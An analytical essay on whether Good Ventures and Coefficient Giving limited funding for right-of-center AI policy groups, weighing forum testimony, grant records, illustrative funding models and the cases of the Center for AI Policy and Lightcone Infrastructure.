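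Good Ventures' preferences have probably mattered less since then, because it provides a smaller share of the money. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and the amount from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled. These figures cover every cause, so funding for policy groups may have grown much less.

American policy grants also have a new judge, Caleb Watney, who took charge of the US AI policy portfolio in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser helped to recruit him, and Muehlhauser's own team now concentrates on AI governance and international policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on. Before that he worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats,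 and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and was a graduate fellow at the libertarian-leaning Mercatus Center. If Habryka was right that the old team didn't know the right people, hiring someone with that career is a sensible remedy. Coefficient Giving did not give that reason for hiring him, and its announcement did not mention conservative groups. Watney wrote that many of the institutions needed to handle AI "don't exist yet", which is close to Muehlhauser's view that good projects were scarcer than money.

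### How far to trust the witnesses

Habryka had lost his own funding from Good Ventures and had told a commenter that he thought Open Philanthropy's policy work had done harm and would probably continue to, which are both reasons to discount his interpretation. But he had talked at length with Open Philanthropy's staff over several years, and he correctly described Good Ventures' limits on right-of-center funding before anyone at Open Philanthropy had acknowledged them publicly.

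Muehlhauser knew the grants far better, but he depended on Good Ventures for much of his budget and wanted more people to apply. His admission about the donor is the most reliable statement in the dispute, because he gained nothing by it. His assurance that money was plentiful is less reliable, because it reflected well on his team and encouraged applications. The donors he had in mind also declined most of what his team sent them. Berger had similar reasons to describe the 2025 change as small, and if he was right, the earlier restriction was small too.

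Nobody disputes that Good Ventures declined to fund some right-of-center advocacy, that Open Philanthropy's staff offered such work to other donors, or that Good Ventures funded groups that talk to both parties. The dispute is over how broad the restriction was and whether other funding made up for it. Everything in these exchanges about what Moskovitz and Tuna wanted is secondhand.

### Party preference and fear of association

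A donor might decline to fund a conservative group because he disagrees with it, a political preference that would hold even if nobody ever learned of the grant. Or he might agree with the group about AI but decline out of reputational caution, because he worries about what his Democratic friends and allies would think. Habryka's phrase about not wanting to be "affiliated" suggests this second motive.

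Fear of being linked to effective altruism or the rationality community is a separate motive. It could explain why a donor dropped LessWrong, but not why he would refuse to fund a conservative think tank with no ties to either community. The person who reposted Habryka's comment treated these motives as one, saying that the donors disliked the rationalist label because it attracted people on the right. That may be part of Moskovitz's objection to the rationality community, but it doesn't explain a reluctance to fund conservative advocates in Washington.

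Muehlhauser's phrase "the right funder" is also consistent with a worry that Good Ventures' name would hurt a conservative group. He wrote in his post that some organizations have more impact when most or all of their money comes from elsewhere, and that others prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's ties to particular grantees or AI companies.

Coefficient Giving's leaders have spoken much more openly about effective altruism than about party politics. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits", but that his organization still shared the movement's goal and funded much of its infrastructure. This openness and continued funding make it unlikely that Coefficient Giving refused conservatives mainly to hide its ties to the movement.

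Some apparent concern about reputation may really be moral objection. A commenter under *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the podcast, argued that Moskovitz had cut ties with the rationality community mainly because he found some of its views racist, and that reputation was secondary. The commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, suggested that people often complain about reputation because that argument is quicker to make than one about racism. This explanation fits Moskovitz's complaint about paying for platforms for people he loathed, but it concerns the rationality community, not Republicans in general.

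Others defended a Democratic tilt as good strategy. One person who replied to Habryka in 2024 would have traded Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for more influence over elections, depending on the numbers, because they considered the coming election extremely important for AI safety and thought most of the useful technical work was happening at AI companies anyway. Habryka objected that avoiding everything connected with one party without saying so was worse than openly giving up the money, because it misled everyone else about who could get funding. After the election, a commenter on the podcast argued that Democrats had been the right party to focus on, since Donald Trump would do on AI whatever someone paid him to do. That argument concerns only one president, but Congress and the state legislatures also make AI policy, and advocates need some Republicans there whoever is in the White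 House.

### The incentive to avoid conservatives

Habryka's incentive argument can hold even if Good Ventures refuses few grants, as long as groups depend on one funder and don't know where that funder's limits are.

A hypothetical policy group receives $2 million a year from its main funder, and another donor offers it $150,000 for a year of outreach to conservatives. The group's director thinks accepting would create a 10% chance of losing the main grant. The expected loss is then $200,000, which is more than the offer, so a director who looks only at the budget refuses. The expected loss would equal the offer if the chance of losing the grant were 7.5%.

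The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Expected loss | Value of the offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200,000 | $150,000 | Refuse |
| The chance of losing the main grant is 5% | $100,000 | $150,000 | Accept |
| The group already had a 4% chance of losing it, so accepting adds only 6 points | $120,000 | $150,000 | Accept |
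| Other donors would replace half the lost money | $100,000 | $150,000 | Accept |
| The offer is $250,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | Accept |
| A dollar of conservative outreach does twice as much good as a dollar of the group's usual work | $200,000 | $300,000 | Accept |
| The main funder would have paid for two years | $400,000 | $150,000 | Refuse |
| Losing the grant would close the group and waste contacts and training worth another $1 million | $300,000 | $150,000 | Refuse |

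The invented group is an extreme case, because its main grant is at the top of the typical range under the later version of Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals, $200,000 to $2 million a year, and its offer is below the bottom. A group with a $1 million main grant and a $200,000 offer would refuse only if it put the chance of losing the main grant above 20%. The argument is strongest for groups that rely on Good Ventures for nearly all their funding, and weak for a new conservative group with no grant to lose, unless its founder hopes to apply for one later.

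Uncertainty about a funder's limits can deter more groups than the limits themselves. Suppose ten groups receive the same offer, and the funder would drop only one of them for accepting. If none knows which one, each sees a 10% risk and all ten refuse. A clear public rule would have kept one group away from conservatives instead of ten. This is the best argument for the openness that Muehlhauser's reader had asked for, and it applies even to someone who does not object to Good Ventures' preferences.

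Nobody has published an estimate of how likely a group was to lose Good Ventures funding over conservative outreach. Habryka's best evidence concerns other areas that Good Ventures had left, including work connected with the rationality community. He wrote that several staff members had confirmed to him that a group doing any such work would generally lose all its funding, with occasional exceptions when the work was a small part of what the group did. He did not say they had confirmed this for conservative outreach. Muehlhauser's statement that many Good Ventures grantees regularly engaged with Republicans suggests that the risk from ordinary meetings and briefings was well under 10%. The risk would have been higher for a group that hired prominent conservatives or publicly adopted their arguments, because that is closer to the right-of-center advocacy that Good Ventures had declined to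 fund.

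## What grant records show

Much of the dispute over right-of-center groups rested on things people had heard in private. Grant lists are public, but they resolve less of the dispute than one might hope, partly because politically sensitive grants are the most likely to be missing from them.

### What an outsider can look up

Open Philanthropy published a short page for most of its grants from 2012 to mid-2025. Coefficient Giving now keeps a database for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases include the "vast majority" of each fund's grants, usually within a few months, and some entries combine several similar grants. Coefficient Giving keeps a few grants private when publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective, especially in "sensitive political or legal environments".

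Open Philanthropy's earlier rules, in *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, were more specific. It withheld some grants to groups working on contentious political issues, because the details could help their opponents prepare, and others because the grantee wanted privacy. A conservative group that took Moskovitz's money might well have wanted privacy, so the list may undercount such groups. Neither set of rules includes the number of grants withheld.

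Tax returns fill only some of the gaps. According to Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions*, the organization usually makes its grant recommendations to the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, or donor-advised funds at two large charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor suggests grants. A private foundation must list every grant it pays in its annual return. Charities that host donor-advised funds also list their recipients, but they combine grants from thousands of accounts without identifying which account paid for each. A return for 2025 can also arrive as late as November 2026.

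Other funders vary in how much they disclose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the results of its rounds, and Manifund, an online platform for small grants, makes everything public. EA Funds pools money from many donors. It announced in *EA Funds has a public grants database* that its list would include all its public grants, with the recipient, the amount and a summary. It had previously published longer reports in which fund managers explained their choices, but these took too much time to write. Longview and Macroscopic publish no comparable count.

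For 2025, Manifund counted 226 public grants, worth about $400 million, from the two funds that cover most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work. It also counted 89 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 234 on its own platform. The average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 at Manifund, so counting grantees by their politics would mean little without the grant amounts.

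The count of 226 also looks incomplete. Coefficient Giving says it made more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical safety research alone, worth $157 million. If each had its own entry, at most 25 entries would remain for everything else, and they would have to average nearly $10 million. More likely, many entries combine several grants, or the databases leave out more than a few grants.

Except on Manifund, the lists leave out declined applications, declined referrals, and gifts that a wealthy person made privately on Open Philanthropy's advice.

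The meaning of a missing entry in the grant records also changed around 2024. Habryka wrote that, until late 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff had told him it would be extraordinary for the organization to reject a grant that most of them considered much better than its average. Muehlhauser disputed this, saying that staff had always disagreed about grants and had never decided by majority vote. Still, Good Ventures almost never refused a recommendation in those years, so a group without a grant had usually failed to convince Open Philanthropy. Since then, a group may have convinced the staff and still received no money.

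### One attempt to check the 2024 list

Habryka made the only attempt at a count in the forum debate. Another participant had answered his claim about conservatives by pointing to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded to build support for foreign aid on the right. Habryka replied that he had meant American politics. He then gave o1-preview, an OpenAI language model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center think tank or organization in the United States. The model found none.

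Another commenter wondered whether the model would have found any left-of-center groups either, so Habryka asked it. The model picked out 11 of 151 grants, worth $6.4 million, or about 4% of the money on the list. These included grants to two groups that campaign for more housing, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a trade association for plant-based food, and a consultancy co-founded by Madeleine Albright, a Democratic secretary of state. The commenter objected that the housing movement also has center-right support, and that global health and animal welfare were not really what the dispute was about. Habryka agreed the answer was not great. He suspected that some of the AI grants leaned left and that the model had missed them.

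None of the 11 was an AI grant, so the check has no direct bearing on AI policy. The model had little information beyond names and short descriptions, and most names don't reveal a political connection as clearly as Clinton does. The spreadsheet also left out rejected applications and private grants, and covered only part of one year. Habryka acknowledged that Good Ventures had changed course less than a year earlier, so few counterexamples would have appeared by then even if he was wrong.

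The check also missed a counterexample. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington, received $552,500 in June 2023, which Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* describes as support for policy research and advocacy. In July 2024 it received another $423,500 for the same purpose, which Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) calls an "exit grant". The July grant may not have been on the spreadsheet yet, since the latest grants the model picked out were from June, or the model may not have identified the foundation as conservative from its name.

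The first grant shows that Good Ventures was willing, at least in 2023, to fund a right-leaning group's work on AI policy. The second ended that support a month after the foundation announced its withdrawals, which fits Habryka's account. But neither entry gives a reason for the exit, so Open Philanthropy's staff may have thought the work was not worth renewing.

Commenters found older grants to right-leaning groups in other areas. In 2021, Open Philanthropy supported a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. It also made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins. So Open Philanthropy had once been willing to be publicly associated with conservatives.

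Other large foundations still fund conservative groups. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) records $165,000 for the think tank's podcast, awarded a month before Good Ventures' exit grant. The American Enterprise Institute, a prominent conservative think tank, received $1 million in general support in 2025, according to Ford Foundation's *American Enterprise Institute for Public Policy Research* (2025). Carnegie Corporation's *R Street Institute* (2025) lists two years of general support for the center-right group. None of this money was for AI safety. These grants suggest that a foundation with a liberal reputation can fund conservatives in public without much trouble, but none of the three foundations has a living donor who also funds Democratic campaigns.

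### What a better count would need

A useful audit would list every group that received money for AI policy work in each year from about 2021 to 2026, and code each one by where its policy staff had worked before, whom it tries to persuade, and how it describes its own politics. Two people would code the groups separately, without seeing who funded them, and report how often they disagreed. The results would show the three codes separately because they can differ. The Horizon Fellowship, for instance, places people in Republican offices but is not a conservative organization.

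The next step would be to compare the share going to conservative groups before and after 2024, in both dollars and number of grants, at Good Ventures and at a funder with a different donor, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the share fell at Good Ventures and rose elsewhere, the donor's preferences would be the likely reason. If it was low at all funders in both periods, Muehlhauser's account of a shortage of projects would be more plausible.

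Annual counts of conservative grantees would be small enough to mislead. If Good Ventures funded 40 AI policy groups a year and each had a 10% chance of being conservative, it would fund an average of four conservative groups a year. It would still fund one or none in about 8% of years by chance, with no change in its funding practices. A fall from four to one in a single year would therefore suggest a change but not establish one.

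An auditor should also record each group's age. The 2024 call for AI governance proposals generally discouraged applications to start new organizations with broad aims, though it allowed new entities with a focused project. It also set a higher standard for general support than for a single project. Muehlhauser invited people to apply if they wanted to start a right-of-center group, but these rules made it harder to propose a typical think tank. Conservatives were probably more likely to need a new organization, since most existing groups had grown out of other circles.

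Nobody appears to have published a count of grantees by political leaning for 2025 or 2026, and Manifund's figures are not broken down that way. Only Coefficient Giving could supply the most useful numbers: how many conservative groups applied, how many its staff investigated or referred, and how many got money. It could publish these totals without naming anyone. In its November newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) announced AI-related grants to two research groups and two training organizations, and none to advocacy groups of any leaning, though the newsletter covers only a sample of its grants.

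### The dispute over Good Ventures' share

A group that Good Ventures would not fund depended on the other donors Open Philanthropy advised, so it matters how much they gave. In late 2024, Habryka said Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of all the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was not true, including for his AI governance team, but gave no figure of his own.

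Habryka and Muehlhauser were partly counting different things. Habryka wanted to count only money that moved because of Open Philanthropy's advice, not grants that donors would have made anyway. Muehlhauser pointed him to an example, apparently a fund that several donors shared. Habryka estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting about $20 million a year into it, and that Open Philanthropy deserved half the credit, or $10 million a year. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. At half credit, the example made up less than 2% of the total, and it would take slightly more than three examples of that size to bring Good Ventures' share below 95%. At full credit, it made up about 3%.

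Habryka's arithmetic is sound, but it rests on one example. The same allowance for credit also works for all the money from other donors, about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024:

Good Ventures' share = 85 / (85 + 15 × credit)

If Open Philanthropy deserves half the credit for the other donors' gifts, the share is about 92%. Open Philanthropy would have to deserve only about 30% of that credit for the share to reach 95%. Habryka had offered to bet that the share was above 90%, and he would have won at half credit.

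Good Ventures' share has since fallen. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Tuna also told Stanford PACS that over $200 million came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. That leaves Good Ventures with about 80% of the total, or 89% if outside gifts are counted at half their value.

All these percentages cover every cause, including global health, so they may not hold for AI governance. Habryka conceded that the share there might be substantially lower and that he knew less about that field. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks in the previous year, but that included biological risks as well as AI. An average share is also of little use for judging the position of a conservative group that Good Ventures would not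 fund, because such a group needed all its money from other donors, even if they supplied half of the field's budget.

### How referrals work, with invented numbers

In its 2024 call, Open Philanthropy asked applicants whether it could show their materials to other funders, and said that agreeing made funding substantially more likely. Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible AI funders his organization advised. The 20 or so others declined most recommendations and mostly wanted to fund a narrow range of projects. Even so, he said that the recommendations often led to groups being funded.

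Both statements can be true, because a project needs only one donor to say yes. If Open Philanthropy refers a project to *n* donors and each independently accepts with probability *p*, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The acceptance rates below are invented because nobody has published real ones.

| Donors asked | Each accepts 2% | Each accepts 5% | Each accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
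| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |

If each donor accepts 5% of projects, 20 donors together fund nearly two thirds of them, while three donors fund about one in seven. For conservative groups, the number of donors who would seriously consider a project was probably smaller than 20. Muehlhauser said that his team recommended right-of-center projects to "several funders".

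The formula assumes that donors decide independently, but many of these donors moved in the same circles and read the same news after FTX collapsed. Suppose that half of all projects have an association that every donor avoids, and that each donor accepts 10% of the rest. The average acceptance rate is still 5%, but if every project asks 20 donors, 44% get funded instead of 64%, and the share can't exceed 50% however many donors they ask. If donors' tastes are more alike, so that only one project in ten appeals to any of them and each donor accepts half of those, 10% of projects get funded when they ask 20 donors and about 9% when they ask three.

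A group that all the donors distrust does worse than these averages. If its politics or associates cut its chance of acceptance by each donor from 5% to 1%, its chance of acceptance by at least one of 20 donors falls from 64% to 18%. Reputational caution could therefore shut out particular groups even when there are many donors, if those donors share the same concerns.

A single enthusiastic donor can make up for this. Someone who wants to fund conservatives and accepts 60% of such referrals gives a group about the same chance of finding a funder as 18 independent donors who each accept 5%. Muehlhauser said his team had consistently found money for right-of-center projects, which would make sense if it knew one or two donors of this kind. Right-of-center groups would then have depended on one or two people. Even a donor who accepts a referral may cover only part of what a group needs.

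Low odds of finding a donor could also discourage staff from investigating a grant. Habryka pointed out that Open Philanthropy would consider whether any donor was likely to pay before it evaluated a grant. If each investigation took 100 hours, staff would spend about 100 hours per grant made through Good Ventures, which funded nearly everything formally recommended to it. They would spend about 156 hours per grant made through referrals with a 64% chance of success, and about 700 if the chance were 14%. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* estimates that a typical investigation also takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. An investigator with too many proposals would therefore have reason to begin with the ones that suited Good Ventures, even without strong views about politics.

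### The 2025 appeal for other donors

Open Philanthropy has itself argued that the field needs other donors. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published on October 2, Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, wrote that their team sometimes found outstanding projects that Good Ventures chose not to pursue. Their example was "some conservative groups that might do influential and helpful work on AI policy". Berger had written the day before that Good Ventures was open to a wider range of right-of-center work, but the example shows that limits remained. It also confirms that staff saw promise in some groups that might not suit the donor, although Berger and Givens did not name any.

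They also argued that the source of money matters more in policy than in work such as delivering medical aid. A right-of-center group benefits from visibly right-of-center donors, they wrote, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of their best grantees also wanted only a minority of their budget to come from any single source such as Good Ventures. A lack of other donors can therefore limit how much Good Ventures gives. A group that wants Good Ventures to provide no more than half its budget, and raises $300,000 elsewhere, can accept only $300,000 from Good Ventures, even if the foundation would give $1 million. Berger and Givens presented this effect as a reason for new donors to give, since each dollar could bring in about one more from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

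They also argued that other funders could correct Open Philanthropy's mistakes. They cited its slowness to fund technical safety research, and were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had already been working on such research. They thought the field was short of money, and estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, far above the guess of under $200 million in Open Philanthropy's 2024 call. The two estimates probably cover different kinds of work.

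Berger and Givens concluded that they could typically point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures was still willing to make. If other donors had already been funding every good project that Good Ventures declined, the best projects left for a new donor should have been little better than those grants. The higher ratio suggests that good projects still lacked funding, which is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's statement a year earlier that projects were scarcer than funding.

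But the estimate covered all AI safety work, so conservative policy groups could have been well funded while, for example, technical research was underfunded. Part of the gain also came from benefits of having varied donors, such as the implicit match. Berger and Givens were asking for money and did not publish the calculation.

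## Groups that lost funding or could not raise it

Funders seldom explain refusals in public, so outsiders learn about them mostly from the groups that were refused. Two groups have described their experience at length. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, closed in 2025 when its money ran out. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost Open Philanthropy's support but survived.

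### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofit, in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules for the most advanced AI systems. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for money. CAIP then had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year, almost all of it for pay and health insurance. It had about $150,000 left, and he wrote that it would have to close unless it raised more within 30 days. It didn't raise enough and closed.

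CAIP's main proposal was a model bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire private auditors. A small federal office could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability, reporting by chip sellers and emergency powers for the government. CAIP published it in April 2024. A year later, it revised the bill to appeal more to Republicans, with a larger role for auditors and less bureaucracy. CAIP did not propose a halt to AI development, because congressional staff had responded to that idea with "blank stares".

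CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years. Green-Lowe wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. He must have meant a fairly small group, because even if all 406 meetings had taken place in the second year, CAIP would have averaged about 100 a quarter, while Congress has 535 members and, by his count, about 250 committees and subcommittees. Still, 406 meetings is a lot of access for an organization with two lobbyists.

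CAIP's achievements with that access are harder to judge. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed, and Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would have breached Washington's norms. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers. CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI companies' chief executives a letter that echoed some of the language in CAIP's candidate survey.

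CAIP had staff who could talk to conservatives. One member of its government relations team had been legislative director for a Republican congressman, and another had advised a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley. Its communications director had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. Green-Lowe did not say how many of the 406 meetings were with Republican offices. The field lost some access to Congress when CAIP closed, but nobody can say how much of it was to conservatives.

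### What funders told CAIP

Money had come easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new employee took him about 80 hours and raising a year's pay for that person took about one. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He had asked eight funders without success:

- Open Philanthropy
- Longview Philanthropy
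- Macroscopic Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds
- Manifund
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded
- Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists
- JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had told them CAIP was not worth funding.

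In the discussion that followed, Green-Lowe said that he was still confused about why they had declined, despite several conversations and emails. One major donor had told him a little about its method, which was to estimate how much good a group's preferred laws would do if they passed and then consider how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this counted against CAIP, because he thought its bill would do far more good than most of what other groups supported, even if it was less likely to pass. But under a method like that, a law that would do 20 times as much good still scores lower if it is 50 times less likely to pass. CAIP's bill had made very little progress, and by Green-Lowe's own account, Congress was not seriously discussing any binding safety requirement for American developers.

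### Green-Lowe's census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe gave his own explanation in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and he blamed the backgrounds of grantmakers. He argued that people who had spent their careers writing research would more easily see its value and be more comfortable funding it.

To check, he went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. To count as a political expert, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. Policy research did not qualify, even at a think tank in Washington. He counted unclear cases and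 people with two to four years of advocacy experience as half an expert, and people with about a year of internships or side projects as 15% of one.

| Background | People | Counted as political experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
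| Total | – | 5 | 19 |

The 1.5 researchers in the third row are three people with substantial research experience, each counted as half.

The result is 3.8 researchers for every political expert, which Green-Lowe rounded to four. The ratio would be 2.2 to one if all five close calls were political experts and 8.6 to one if all five were researchers. The close calls included unfilled jobs at Longview. He also counted a few recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. None of this is likely to reverse the finding that researchers outnumber political experts at these funders.

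The funders also consult political advisers outside their own staff. Green-Lowe thought many of these advisers were too junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, and that grantmakers faced no consequences for ignoring them. He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he thought none of them answered his main point.

A preference for research could explain why advocacy gets little money year after year. It explains CAIP's sudden loss less well, because the funders' staff can't have changed enough between 2024 and 2025 to halve CAIP's income. In April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP, Open Philanthropy even hired someone Green-Lowe considered a real governance expert. The census also can't show that the staff's backgrounds caused the preference, since a funder that has already decided to support research will naturally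 hire researchers.

### Hiring mistakes, the risk of backfire and the press

A former CAIP employee who wrote a postmortem gave more weight to the group's own failings. Several people who knew the funding world had told the employee that these failings mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise, and a reorganization fixed only some of this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early.

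Thomas Larsen, a CAIP co-founder with many contacts in AI safety, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and writing to CAIP's daily work. A commenter guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally, and another replied that one person's loss of interest should never be a reason to defund a working organization. Green-Lowe agreed that this was the most important part of the story. He blamed funders' lack of formal criteria, which let them rely too much on a single fact.

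Funders may also have worried that advocacy could do harm. The former employee thought that few of them opposed it outright, but that many expected outstanding leaders and staff with long experience in Congress or AI safety, which very few groups have. Their main concern was that a careless group could make AI safety look like one party's cause or help pass a flawed law, which Congress would be unlikely to repeal. Some also believed that a weak group uses up the time congressional staff will give the subject. The former employee doubted this, and thought Senator Richard Blumenthal had probably left a CAIP event more interested in AI risk.

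A donor who refuses a grant for fear of making AI safety partisan is worried about the cause, which is different from reputational caution, though either can lead a donor to refuse. That worry does not fit CAIP well, because it had deliberately built relationships with offices in both parties and rewritten its main proposal with Republicans in mind.

The testimony that comes closest to describing reputational caution is from a commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal who worked in government relations. The commenter wrote that "an effective effort" to tie AI safety advocacy groups to their funders had raised the risk for any prominent donor who supported federal policy work. Reporters could easily have made that connection in CAIP's case, since Green-Lowe openly says he has been a rationalist and effective altruist for 15 years. But the commenter had never worked with CAIP and did not know whether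 the coverage had affected any of its funders.

Another commenter under the appeal suspected that funders with investments in AI companies, or with friends who had them, avoided groups that might slow AI development. The commenter noted that Tallinn was an exception, because he had invested early in the AI company Anthropic and still funded CAIP.

CAIP's legal form also narrowed its funding options. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP several times, had announced that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. A private donor had pledged money to a partner charity that CAIP was setting up, but the Internal Revenue Service had not yet approved the charity.

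### The likeliest reason for the refusals

A low opinion of CAIP in particular, fair or not, best explains the refusals. Fear of association doesn't easily explain why such a range of funders said no. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Alexander are at the center of the rationality community and had little to lose from supporting a group with ties to it. According to the former employee, Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group, for both its charitable and its lobbying work. So neither lobbying nor public association with a lobbying group was enough to rule out a grant.

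One commenter similarly argued that if funders had admired CAIP but felt unable to support it, some would probably have recommended it to bolder private donors or praised it in public, as an Open Philanthropy grantmaker had done for Lightcone. Nobody is known to have done either for CAIP. The timing also doesn't suggest that press coverage caused CAIP's funding problems. Politico's main articles about the field's donors appeared in late 2023 and early 2024, and CAIP was still raising money easily in 2024.

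The eight refusals are weaker evidence about CAIP's quality than they seem, because the funders did not decide independently. Some relied on what third parties told them, and a few people's low opinion could have reached all eight funders. Funders also have good reasons to keep criticism private, so outsiders cannot check whether it was accurate. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, for many reasons, and that a refusal alone did not show which one applied.

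Green-Lowe's explanation probably accounts for some of the difficulty. The former employee estimated that about 2.5% of AI safety money, or roughly $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy, and was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. With so little money available for advocacy, a group with a mixed reputation will struggle to raise funds. A research group with the same hiring problems might have found funding for another year.

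### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone, which Habryka runs, had received substantial funding from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists two general support grants from September 2022 worth $4.5 million over two years. The site copied this record from Open Philanthropy's entry but marks it as having failed a source check, so the figure may be unreliable.

Lightcone lost that support when Good Ventures withdrew from work connected with the rationality community in 2024. A grantmaker who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone wrote in a comment on one of Lightcone's fundraising posts that, because of the withdrawal, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. The grantmaker was not sure what it would have decided.

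The grantmaker thought that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, had done a great deal to bring people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023, inviting many of those it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, and the two sites had influenced many of their careers. But the grantmaker thought the survey was weak evidence about harm, because people who had good experiences are more likely to respond. It also thought that extra money might improve LessWrong less than other grantees, since users write most of the site's content. It guessed, with what it called "a very made-up number", that returns diminished three to ten times as steeply as at many other groups.

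Lightcone's case is close to the best kind of evidence that reputational caution cost a group its funding. Staff who knew the group thought well of it, but their donors ruled out the whole area, partly for reputational reasons. However, the staff never finished evaluating Lightcone, so they might have cut its funding anyway. Some people also thought Lightcone's own conduct was reason enough to refuse it funding. One commenter, who had read the transcript of Habryka's podcast with Aceso Under Glass, called the podcast a "self-indulgent whinge" that could by itself explain the donors' lack of interest.

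### How an "obviously low risk" rule would work

Aceso Under Glass reported Habryka's claim that a grant's risk to Good Ventures' reputation had to be obviously low, not just low. Such a rule would affect far more groups than Lightcone.

An invented example shows how much difference the word "obviously" would make. Suppose the donors would accept any grant with less than a 5% chance of embarrassing them, and staff's best estimate is 2% for both a university research lab and a new advocacy group. Staff know many labs, so they are confident that the lab's true risk is between 1% and 3%. They have never worked with the advocacy group's founders, and its risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. Both projects would pass a rule that risk must be low, but only the lab would pass a rule that it must be obviously low, because staff can't assure the donors that the advocacy group's risk is below 5%.

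This would matter less if staff and donors spoke often, because a grantmaker could describe the founders and ask the donors what worried them. Without those conversations, the grantmaker has to guess, and a wrong guess could make the donors less willing to trust the next recommendation, so it is safer to drop the project. Staff with time to discuss only ten doubtful cases a year with donors would also tend to choose the largest, and a $300,000 grant to an advocacy group would rarely be among them.

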